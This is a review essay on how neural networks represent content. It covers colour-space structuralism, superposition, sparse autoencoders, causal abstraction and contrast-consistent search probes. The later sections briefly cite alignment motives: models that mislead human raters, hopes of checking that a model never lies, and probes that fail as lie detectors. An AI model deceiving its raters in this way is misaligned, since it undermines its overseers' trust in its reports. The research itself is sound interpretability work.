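Lässig trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these units and tried to identify them from the cosine similarities between their incoming weights. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orders of the units and kept the one whose similarities best matched the average pattern in five networks with labeled units.

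The method identified every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. With two of the ten units, it did no better than chance even in the dropout networks, because two units have only one similarity between them, and it stays the same if they are swapped. The method's advantage over guessing grew as Lässig added more units.

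These results show that a network's relational structure can be asymmetrical enough, and similar enough from one training run to the next, to single out one content from ten. The method also worked well between networks with different hidden layers. But the method depended on the five labelled networks and on knowing that the units stood for digits. Lässig acknowledges this by writing the measured quantity as H(I | R, C), where C is the context.

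Lässig regards this as a practical limit, because a trained decoder used the similarities to classify dropout networks by whether they had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. However, that decoder also selected from a list, after training on labelled examples. A decoder trained on many more kinds of network would have a longer list, but somebody would still have to supply it.

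The comparison between the two training methods also counts against the idea that structure determines content. Both kinds of network recognized digits about equally well. If the similarities among output units determined what they represent, the unit for 3 would have less definite content in a network trained without dropout, even though it responds to 3s about as reliably. More plausibly, both units represent the same thing, and an observer who sees only the weights can recover it more easily from the network trained with dropout.

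### Structure that a system uses

Some theories keep structural similarity as the basis of content but add conditions on how a system uses it. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, require a mechanism that refers to a target, identifies its characteristics and evaluates the information, for example by checking it against another source. Suppose the Leeds and Lyon warehouses have the same layout, so one floor plan fits both. The Leeds robot uses its copy to steer round the Leeds warehouse and corrects the copy when it finds that a door there is locked. On such a theory, its copy is a plan of the Leeds warehouse, even though it matches the Lyon warehouse just as well.

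Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets similar conditions for the kind of representation that theories of mind usually try to explain. The state must have a target, the system must use the state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and the system itself must be able to register an error. A position in a statistical space does not meet these conditions by itself, however complex the space is. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, instead start with an interpretation of a network's vectors and work out how each processing step preserves or changes it. They state that their framework does not explain why a state has one content rather than another.

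### Colours and their neighbours

Lässig is mainly interested in consciousness. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it, but a brain state that is an experience of a red square could not equally be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig suggests that the relations among brain states might explain the difference.

Structuralists about consciousness identify each experience by its place in a space of similarities. If people rate how alike various colours look, we can use their ratings to arrange the colours, with orange near red and far from blue. According to *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, the experience of a particular shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from every other shade. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, adds that the structure of maps in the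 brain mirrors that of such a space. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) turn this into a test, by which brain activity can underlie experiences only if it preserves the similarities among them.

*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that collected similarity judgments of 93 colours and aligned different people's colour spaces without assuming that one person's red corresponded to another's. People with typical colour vision seem to have colour spaces with much the same structure. Researchers can use methods like this without accepting structuralism as a theory of what experience is, so *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) defends the methods separately from the theory.

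A mathematical structure might describe experiences without being part of them. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) shows how easily this happens. Many approaches in effect accept a structure if its elements correspond to aspects of experience and its axioms hold. But any set of colour experiences can be given one topology in which every colour is separate from the rest, and another that only divides the colours into two groups. The two structures are incompatible, yet both meet these conditions, and we can construct either without knowing anything about colour. Newman's objection relies on much the same fact, that we can assign structures to a set without knowing what its members are like.

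Kleiner and Ludwig therefore require an aspect of experience that corresponds to the structure. When one experience changes into another, this aspect must change if and only if the change breaks the structure. For example, someone who looks at three colours may experience orange as more like red than like blue. This experienced similarity is the aspect that corresponds to the structure of relative similarity.

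### The inverted spectrum

The traditional objection to identifying colour experiences by their relations is the inverted spectrum, which goes back to John Locke. *inverting qualia with group theory* describes an imaginary twin who has a blue experience on seeing blood or a fire engine but calls it "red". The twin's other colours change to fit, with the red–green and yellow–blue axes of colour space swapped. If the swap preserved every similarity between colours, the twin would give the same similarity ratings as everyone else. The twin's experiences would then have the same structure as other people's but feel different.

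One reply is that human colour space is too irregular for such a swap. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person whose yellow and blue had traded places would judge some pairs differently. This irregularity distinguishes the two colours, as irregularity distinguishes the days in the weekday ring. Lyre's structuralism also supports a more radical reply, rejecting inversion altogether. If an experience of red is only a certain place in the structure, the twin has nothing else that could have been swapped.

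The second reply still depends on the first. Suppose colour space had a symmetry that exchanged red and green. The two experiences would then have the same relations to the rest of the space, although one person can have both and easily tell them apart. A structuralist could say that they differ, because they are far apart in the space, but not how they differ.

Irregularity rules out only swaps within colour space. A creature's experiences of smell, for example, could still stand in exactly the same relations as our experiences of colour. Hendren and colleagues therefore treat a match between two people's similarity structures as necessary for their experiences to be the same, but not enough to establish that they are. They hope to answer Newman's objection with integrated information theory, which was originated by Giulio Tononi, one of the co-authors. The theory holds that each experience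 has its own causal structure, apart from its relations to other experiences. Hendren and colleagues admit that the structure they propose for colours is so far only a placeholder.

### What would follow for AI systems

A modest version of structuralism holds that structure settles what an experience is like in a system that has experiences. On this view, if a language model had experiences, researchers could find out whether red looked the same to it as to us by comparing the distances between its representations of colours with the distances between colours in human perception. This comparison is already feasible, since Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' representations of colours reflected the geometry of human colour perception.

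A bolder version, in which any system with the right structure has the experience, would imply that a paint company's table of colour similarities sees red, which few people would accept. Structuralists can exclude the table by requiring the structure to exist in a brain, or in something that works like one in the relevant ways, but then something besides the similarities determines which systems have experiences. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* makes a related distinction between the character of experience, which structural methods describe, and its presence, which most other experiments investigate. Lässig does not claim that the digit networks are conscious, and treats unambiguous representation as necessary for consciousness but probably not sufficient.

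*How-tests for consciousness* points out that researchers need some first-person access to experience before they can match its structure to anything in the brain. They rely on people's reports of how similar two colours look. A language model can also produce such reports, but it has learned from text written by sighted people, so it could give the same reports whether or not it experienced colour.

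## Finding the units inside one model, 2022–2026

When a delivery robot meets a locked door in a dark aisle, one activation vector encodes both facts. To tell whether the robot is in the same state at a locked door in a lit aisle, an engineer has to separate the part of the vector that concerns the lock from the part that concerns the light. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that certain networks have no separable parts, and left it to their critics to find some. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such parts in two main ways. Some divide the activations into parts statistically, then interpret them. Others propose an algorithm and search for parts of the network that play the causal roles it describes.

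### More features than dimensions

Researchers call the units they are looking for features. A feature is usually a direction in activation space, and the further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A model may need many more features than it has dimensions, and representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. A two-dimensional space, for example, has room for only two directions at right angles, so if there are three features, some of their directions must overlap.

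Suppose a robot has a layer of two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

```
door locked  = (1, 0)
aisle dark   = (−0.5, 0.87)
battery low  = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The layer's vector is the sum of the directions for the features that are present. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the inner product of the vector with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with 0.

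| Features present | Vector | Inner products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Locked and dark | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, gives weaker readings when two are, and fails when three are. It is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of moments, independently of the others, a given pair will occur together in only one moment in 10,000.

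*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations:

```
f  = the values of M features
x  = W f                  a layer of N units, with N less than M
f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)        the network's attempt to recover f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b.
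```

The trained networks arranged their features in triangles, pentagons, tetrahedrons and other regular shapes. A pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, but when one feature is present, its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31. An offset of −0.31 removes the false readings but also reduces the true one from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the general trade-off, in which the network suppresses small, rare interference but shrinks the values it keeps. *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that it is very unclear how far these results extend to real networks.

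In the robot's layer, the first unit responds to all three features, so we can't identify any of them from that unit alone. Ramsey and his co-authors observed that every hidden unit in their network helped to store many propositions. If superposition is common, this observation doesn't rule out separate parts in a network's activations, because the parts could be overlapping directions. Superposition doesn't affect their argument about lasting beliefs, because that argument was about the weights.

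### How a sparse autoencoder divides a vector

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the model they are studying. It has two parts. The encoder converts a vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are 0. The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the method this way:

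```
x = an activation vector of the model
f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)       encoder: the latents
y = W_dec f + b_dec          decoder: the rebuilt vector

loss = ‖x − y‖² + λ S(f)
```

Here σ removes negative values. The first term of the loss, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest version, S(f) is the sum of the latents' values. A newer version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each vector. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space, and the full set of latents is called a dictionary.

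The penalty makes training favour some directions over others. For example, two dictionaries can both rebuild the vector (1, 0) perfectly. One uses a single latent that points in exactly that direction, with a value of 1. The other uses two latents, at 45 degrees on either side, each with a value of 0.71. The penalty is λ for the first dictionary and 1.41λ for the second. Over many vectors, training therefore favours directions that often occur alone.

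Researchers can compute the loss from the activation vectors alone, without seeing the text that produced them, so the objective is purely formal. Nicholas Shea had proposed that a theory of a network's vehicles should develop alongside a theory of their contents. Here, researchers identify the vehicles first, then collect the passages that activate each latent most strongly and either read them or ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Until it is described, a latent has only a number, which in the terms of Pierucci and colleagues designates a state without interpreting it.

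The descriptions can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the single latent that did best on each classification task. The best latent for judging whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women, which makes sense. But some latents had incorrect descriptions, and others did well on a task despite seeming unrelated to its subject.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

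If an autoencoder discovers features that a model already has, training it twice on the same model should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one part of the model's sixth layer. Both autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

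The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used a standard matching algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other in the way that maximised the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 30 per cent were shared.

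With seven more autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each of the nine dictionaries, on average, still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately which passages would activate it. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones.

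One explanation is that the model has a long but definite list of features and each run finds only some of them. The dictionaries would then be incomplete, but their features could still be real. The evidence partly fits, because the latents that were active most often tended to turn up in every run, as expected if common features are easy to find and finding rare ones is a matter of luck. But larger dictionaries have room for more of the list, so on the simplest version of this explanation they should agree more, and they agreed less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. This conclusion matters for the hope, which they trace to earlier researchers, that a complete list would let someone check that a model never lies.

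The instability also depends on the method. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of the language model GPT-2 had used that penalty and smaller dictionaries, and found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared.

### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary to test whether autoencoders find units that are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

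One test for completeness moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilt the activation vectors more accurately, the new latent had added missing information. If it did worse, the new latent duplicated information already there. Many latents added missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that the dictionary with 768 lacked. The closest latent in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activated the "make sure" latent, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error.

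A larger dictionary, however, may represent combinations of features instead of adding new ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary because fewer of its latents are active at once.

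Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. This second-level autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. When the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they came from, it chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

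These results make it hard to use latents to decide whether a model is in the same state twice. With the dictionary of six, a blue square and a blue circle put the model in partly the same state, because both activate the latent for blue, but with the dictionary of nine they have no latent in common. The model and its activation vectors haven't changed, only the researcher's choice of dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and say they are uncertain whether any units would suit every task.

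### Latents that do nothing

A latent might also reliably match some property of the input even if the model does not use it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using small models trained on artificial languages, where they knew the rules that generated every sentence.

One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front. "+ 2 3" is complete, while "+ × 2 3" needs one more expression, because "× 2 3" is only the first of the two terms to be added. One of the autoencoder's latents was active exactly when one more expression was required, so it looked like part of a counter.

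Menon and colleagues then gave the model unfinished sequences and fixed this latent at its largest observed value, at 0, or at the negative of its largest value while the model completed them. If the model had relied on the latent, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression, or some other value should have disrupted the count. In the four sequences they report, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model supplied exactly that many at every setting, so it must have kept count without relying on this latent.

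For a second language, a simple fragment of English, the autoencoder found a latent that was active only on adjectives. Fixing this latent at different values had essentially no effect on how often the model produced each part of speech. In Baker and colleagues' terms, both latents carried information, but nothing showed that the model used it.

Menon and colleagues also added a third term to the autoencoder's loss, which rewards latents when blending two sets of them produces a matching blend of the model's two outputs. With this term, changing the adjective latent did shift the parts of speech the model produced as expected, since only nouns can follow adjectives in this language. The method worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, where the word itself determines what can come next, but not for nouns, where what can come next depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. It also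 failed for both non-English languages. The sentences became less grammatical once the effect was large.

The models in this study had only two layers, and Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed the behaviour of larger language models by manipulating features. So some latents have effects and others may not. We cannot tell which kind a latent is from a description based on the inputs that activate it.

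### Starting from a causal role

The alternative is to make causal role the standard from the beginning. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out the theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and fixing its value.

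An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching results:

```
i    = an intervention on the network
ω(i) = the corresponding intervention on the algorithm
τ    = a map from states of the network to states of the algorithm

τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)
```

This makes the functionalist idea of a state's role testable. Aydede used Ramsey's method to identify the symbol K as whatever takes the place of x in a list of rules. Here the list comes from the algorithm, and researchers run an experiment to find out whether anything in the network takes the place of x.

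Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and other animals. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the shapes either match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is yes for two triangles and two stars, and also for a triangle with a star and a circle with a square. It is no for two triangles and a circle with a square. Neural networks have learned to do this in a way that extends to new shapes, which some researchers had argued only a system that manipulates symbols could do.

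An obvious algorithm has three steps:

```
B1 = 1 if the first two shapes match, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if the last two shapes match, otherwise 0
C  = yes if B1 equals B2, otherwise no
```

A network could give all the right answers without having any state that plays the role of B1. An interchange intervention tests for one by setting a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Take these two inputs:

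| Input | First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle | circle, square | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source | star, heart | moon, moon | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base, with B1 from the source | | | 0 | 0 | yes |

The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the part of the hidden layer she thinks corresponds to B1. She then runs it on the base input, replaces that part with the recorded values, and lets the later layers finish the calculation. If she has found B1, the network should answer yes, even though it answers no to each input on its own. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

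### Why the activations must be rotated

Finding B1 can be easy in a network built by hand. Geiger and colleagues describe such a network, which represents each shape as a number. One hidden unit holds the first number minus the second, another holds the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. The two units have equal values only if the shapes match, so together they play the role of B1.

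Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Suppose that a trained network has two hidden units, one holding B1 + B2 and the other B1 − B2:

```
base:    B1 = 1, B2 = 0    units (1, 1)
source:  B1 = 0, B2 = 1    units (1, −1)
needed:  B1 = 0, B2 = 0    units (0, 0)
```

Replacing the first unit's value with its value from the source changes nothing, because both are 1. Replacing the second unit's value gives (1, −1), which changes B2 as well as B1. No exchange of whole units gives (0, 0).

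The researcher can solve this by measuring positions along the plane's diagonals, which are its original axes turned by 45 degrees. B1 is half the sum of the two units, and B2 is half their difference. She replaces B1 with its value from the source, leaves B2 alone, converts back to the original units, and gets (0, 0). She has divided the same network states into different variables.

A method called distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation of the hidden layer automatically. A program starts with some rotation, carries out many interchange interventions, and adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights unchanged. In earlier experiments that Geiger and colleagues describe, no grouping of whole units in a trained network matched the same-or-different algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal it. Under the revised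 theory, a network implements an algorithm if a reversible map from some permitted class, such as the rotations, can turn its states into variables that can be grouped to match the algorithm's.

### From causal role to content

For Geiger and colleagues, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can be wrong. The variable B2 meets all three conditions. Its value normally depends on whether the last two shapes match, the answer depends on its value, and somebody could set it to 0 when the shapes match, which would make the answer wrong. The network states that play the role of B2 then inherit its content, so they represent that the two shapes are the same.

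This account offers a way to extend content from a system's inputs and outputs to its internal states. It assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so it does not derive content from causal role alone. For example, B2 represents that two faces have the same expression if the last two inputs represent faces, or that two arrows point the same way if those inputs represent arrows. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave aside how the inputs get their contents, which is where the Twin Earth cases arise.

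The third condition causes a difficulty. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that one particular pair of different shapes puts it in the "same" state, and it gives the wrong answer. Another algorithm, with that exception written into its rule for B2, fits the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm the network made no error. We can say that the network misrepresents the shapes only if we prefer the algorithm that fits it less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do, or that a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. Either reason may be good, but both go beyond the causal structure that the interventions reveal.

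### Maps that match anything

Distributed alignment search trains its rotation to match the behaviour of the algorithm the researcher hopes to find, so the map between network and algorithm may itself create the match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, then under their assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as the interventions use values that come from actual inputs.

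The most important assumptions are that each hidden layer keeps enough information to determine the input exactly, and that for every possible answer, some setting of the layer produces it. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can then recover the input from the hidden layer, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the intervention, and choose a setting that makes the network give that answer. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps. The theorem resembles the argument that a warehouse wall runs a robot's program, but it is stronger because the match holds under interventions as well as when the network runs normally.

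Sutter and colleagues then tested how much of this happens in practice. They trained a small network on the same-or-different task and compared rotations with more flexible, non-linear maps, which were themselves reversible neural networks. With rotations, the algorithm was easier to find in early layers than in the third, as in previous work. With the flexible maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps achieved over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights that had never learned the task.

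They found the same with language models. Their second task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. Only the two larger of the four Pythia model sizes they used learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size. An untrained model has no method for choosing between Ann and Bob, so the match must have come from the map.

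The flexible maps did no better than about 50 per cent for a third algorithm for the shapes task, which copies the first shape and then computes the answer in one step, perhaps because they were still not flexible enough. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was also low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that it will work on inputs outside the sample.

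### Which maps to allow

If researchers allow only linear maps such as rotations, the theorem no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while the flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear maps were tracking something real, but say they cannot justify it formally. The usual reason for using linear maps is the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly, and a method that assumes this hypothesis can't also test it. Linear maps are not entirely reliable either, since they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model itself got the right answer.

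In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that some reversible map reveals, because the map would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation explains what the network does. We nearly always want an explanation to cover inputs we have not yet tested. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we can expect her to succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. A map that relies on peculiarities of the tested inputs supports no such prediction. They therefore want to allow only maps that reflect how the system works and learns.

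This gives a better reason to prefer linear maps than the assumption that features are linear. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. By the same standard, the flexible map was a poor explanation because it failed on new names, even though it did well on the old ones.

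But the standard does not always favour linear maps. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can learn to store the sequence in a form that no linear map separates. Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, and they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system and task. An engineer who reports that the robots in Leeds and Lyon both have a state with the role of "locked" should therefore also report which maps she allowed and whether the match held for doors she had not used to find it.

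## Searching for a model's beliefs by their logical pattern, 2022–2026

An interchange intervention can show that a network has a state with the role of B1 only after somebody has written an algorithm that contains B1. Nobody has such an algorithm for a language model's beliefs, but logic partly describes how beliefs should relate to each other. For example, anyone who believes that Lyon is in France should disbelieve that it isn't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this pattern to search for what a model takes to be true, without using statements labeled true or false.

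Collin Burns and his colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on people's judgments. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make mistakes the raters can't detect. Researchers can train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but only where people know the answers. In the post *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns hoped that methods without labels might recover the beliefs of models that know more than we do.

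### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researcher writes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", then runs the model on both and records the activation vector at the end of each.

The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, she calculates the average of all the "Yes" vectors and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" vectors. This is the normalization step. She then trains a probe on the normalized vectors:

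```
u  = a normalized activation vector
p  = σ(θ · u + b)     the probe's score for that text
                      (σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1)
p⁺ = score of the "Yes" text
p⁻ = score of the "No" text

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
confidence loss  = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²
total loss       = their sum, averaged over the questions
```

Training adjusts the direction θ and the offset b to reduce the total loss. The consistency loss is 0 when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss pushes one score towards 0. After training, the probe's answer is yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

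The losses are computed only from pairs of numbers, so the search is formal in Fodor's sense. But to build the pairs, the researcher needs to know that "Yes" and "No" are opposite answers.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, far weaker than those of 2026, using ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labelled answers gave 83.7 per cent.

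They also put wrongly answered questions before each new question. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggested that the model still represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones. However, the models behaved much the same when the earlier answers were correct, so the added questions may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

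### Sixteen ways to answer four questions

Suppose we apply CCS to only four questions. Here are three of the ways a probe could answer them:

| Question | Truth | Exact reverse | "Yes" for cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Lyon in France? | yes | no | yes |
| Is Leeds in Spain? | no | yes | yes |
| Are cats mammals? | yes | no | no |
| Can penguins fly? | no | yes | no |

A probe that gives every text a score of 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but a confidence loss of 0.5², or 0.25. A probe that answers yes with scores of 1 and 0, and no with scores of 0 and 1, has no loss of either kind, whichever questions it answers yes to. There are 16 ways to answer the four questions, and all of them have a total loss of 0, including the correct set of answers and its exact reverse. Burns and colleagues avoided choosing between those two by scoring the probe both ways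 and reporting the higher accuracy, so the reported accuracy could not fall below 50 per cent.

Restricting the probe to linear directions rules out two of the sixteen patterns. After normalization, the "Yes" vectors and the "No" vectors each average zero, so θ · u + b averages b over each set. A probe that answered yes to everything would need positive values on the "Yes" vectors and negative values on the "No" vectors, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The same argument rules out answering no to everything, which leaves 14 patterns.

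The number of additional patterns the restriction excludes depends on how the vectors are arranged. Suppose the layer has two units, and the normalized vectors for the four "Yes" texts are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), with the opposite vectors for the "No" texts. The first unit tracks the truth and the second distinguishes cities from animals. A linear probe answers yes on one side of a line through the centre of this square, so each side must contain two neighbouring corners. This leaves four possible patterns: the truth, "yes for cities", and the reverse of each. But in a layer with many more units than there are questions, all 14 may remain possible.

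A linear probe's scores never quite reach 0 and 1, but they get closer for some patterns than for others. Suppose the second unit's activations are three times as large as the first's. With a weight of 3 on the first unit alone, the probe separates true from false with scores of about 0.95 and 0.05 and a loss of 0.002. With the same weight on the second unit alone, it separates cities from animals with a loss of practically zero. Training therefore tends to find the pattern with the larger difference in activations. Burns and colleagues tested their probe on new questions, which shows that it hadn't just memorized its training questions, but a probe for cities would recognize new cities too.

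### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the same problem arises for any set of questions:

```
h = 1 or 0 for each question, chosen in any way at all
p⁺ = h,  p⁻ = 1 − h

consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0
confidence loss  = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0
```

A second theorem covers probes whose scores fall between 0 and 1. If a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2, we can replace them with 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from yes to no, but both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is the same. The confidence loss is also the same once we correct it to treat scores near 1 like scores near 0. By doing this for any questions we choose, we can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, with the same loss. The theorems show that such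 probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them.

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on labelled reviews could still classify them, so the model had not lost the information.

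Real data rarely contain anything so obvious. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The researchers chose her opinion of each review at random and included it in the prompt. CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

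A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. In it, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not state her answer to the final question, so the model had to infer it. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on the other topics.

The logical pattern may also have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, regardless of whether scores add up to 1. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired vectors, it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. Most of the accuracy seems to come from pairing the texts,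 which cancels out nearly everything except the answer.

### Probes that ignore "not"

Training a probe on labelled statements does not guarantee that it has found truth either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of the model LLaMA 30b, using labelled statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a new set of scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

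Their CCS probes had losses close to 0 but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which normalization was supposed to prevent. These figures come from a small non-linear network, so the argument about averages that rules out a probe answering "yes" to everything doesn't apply.

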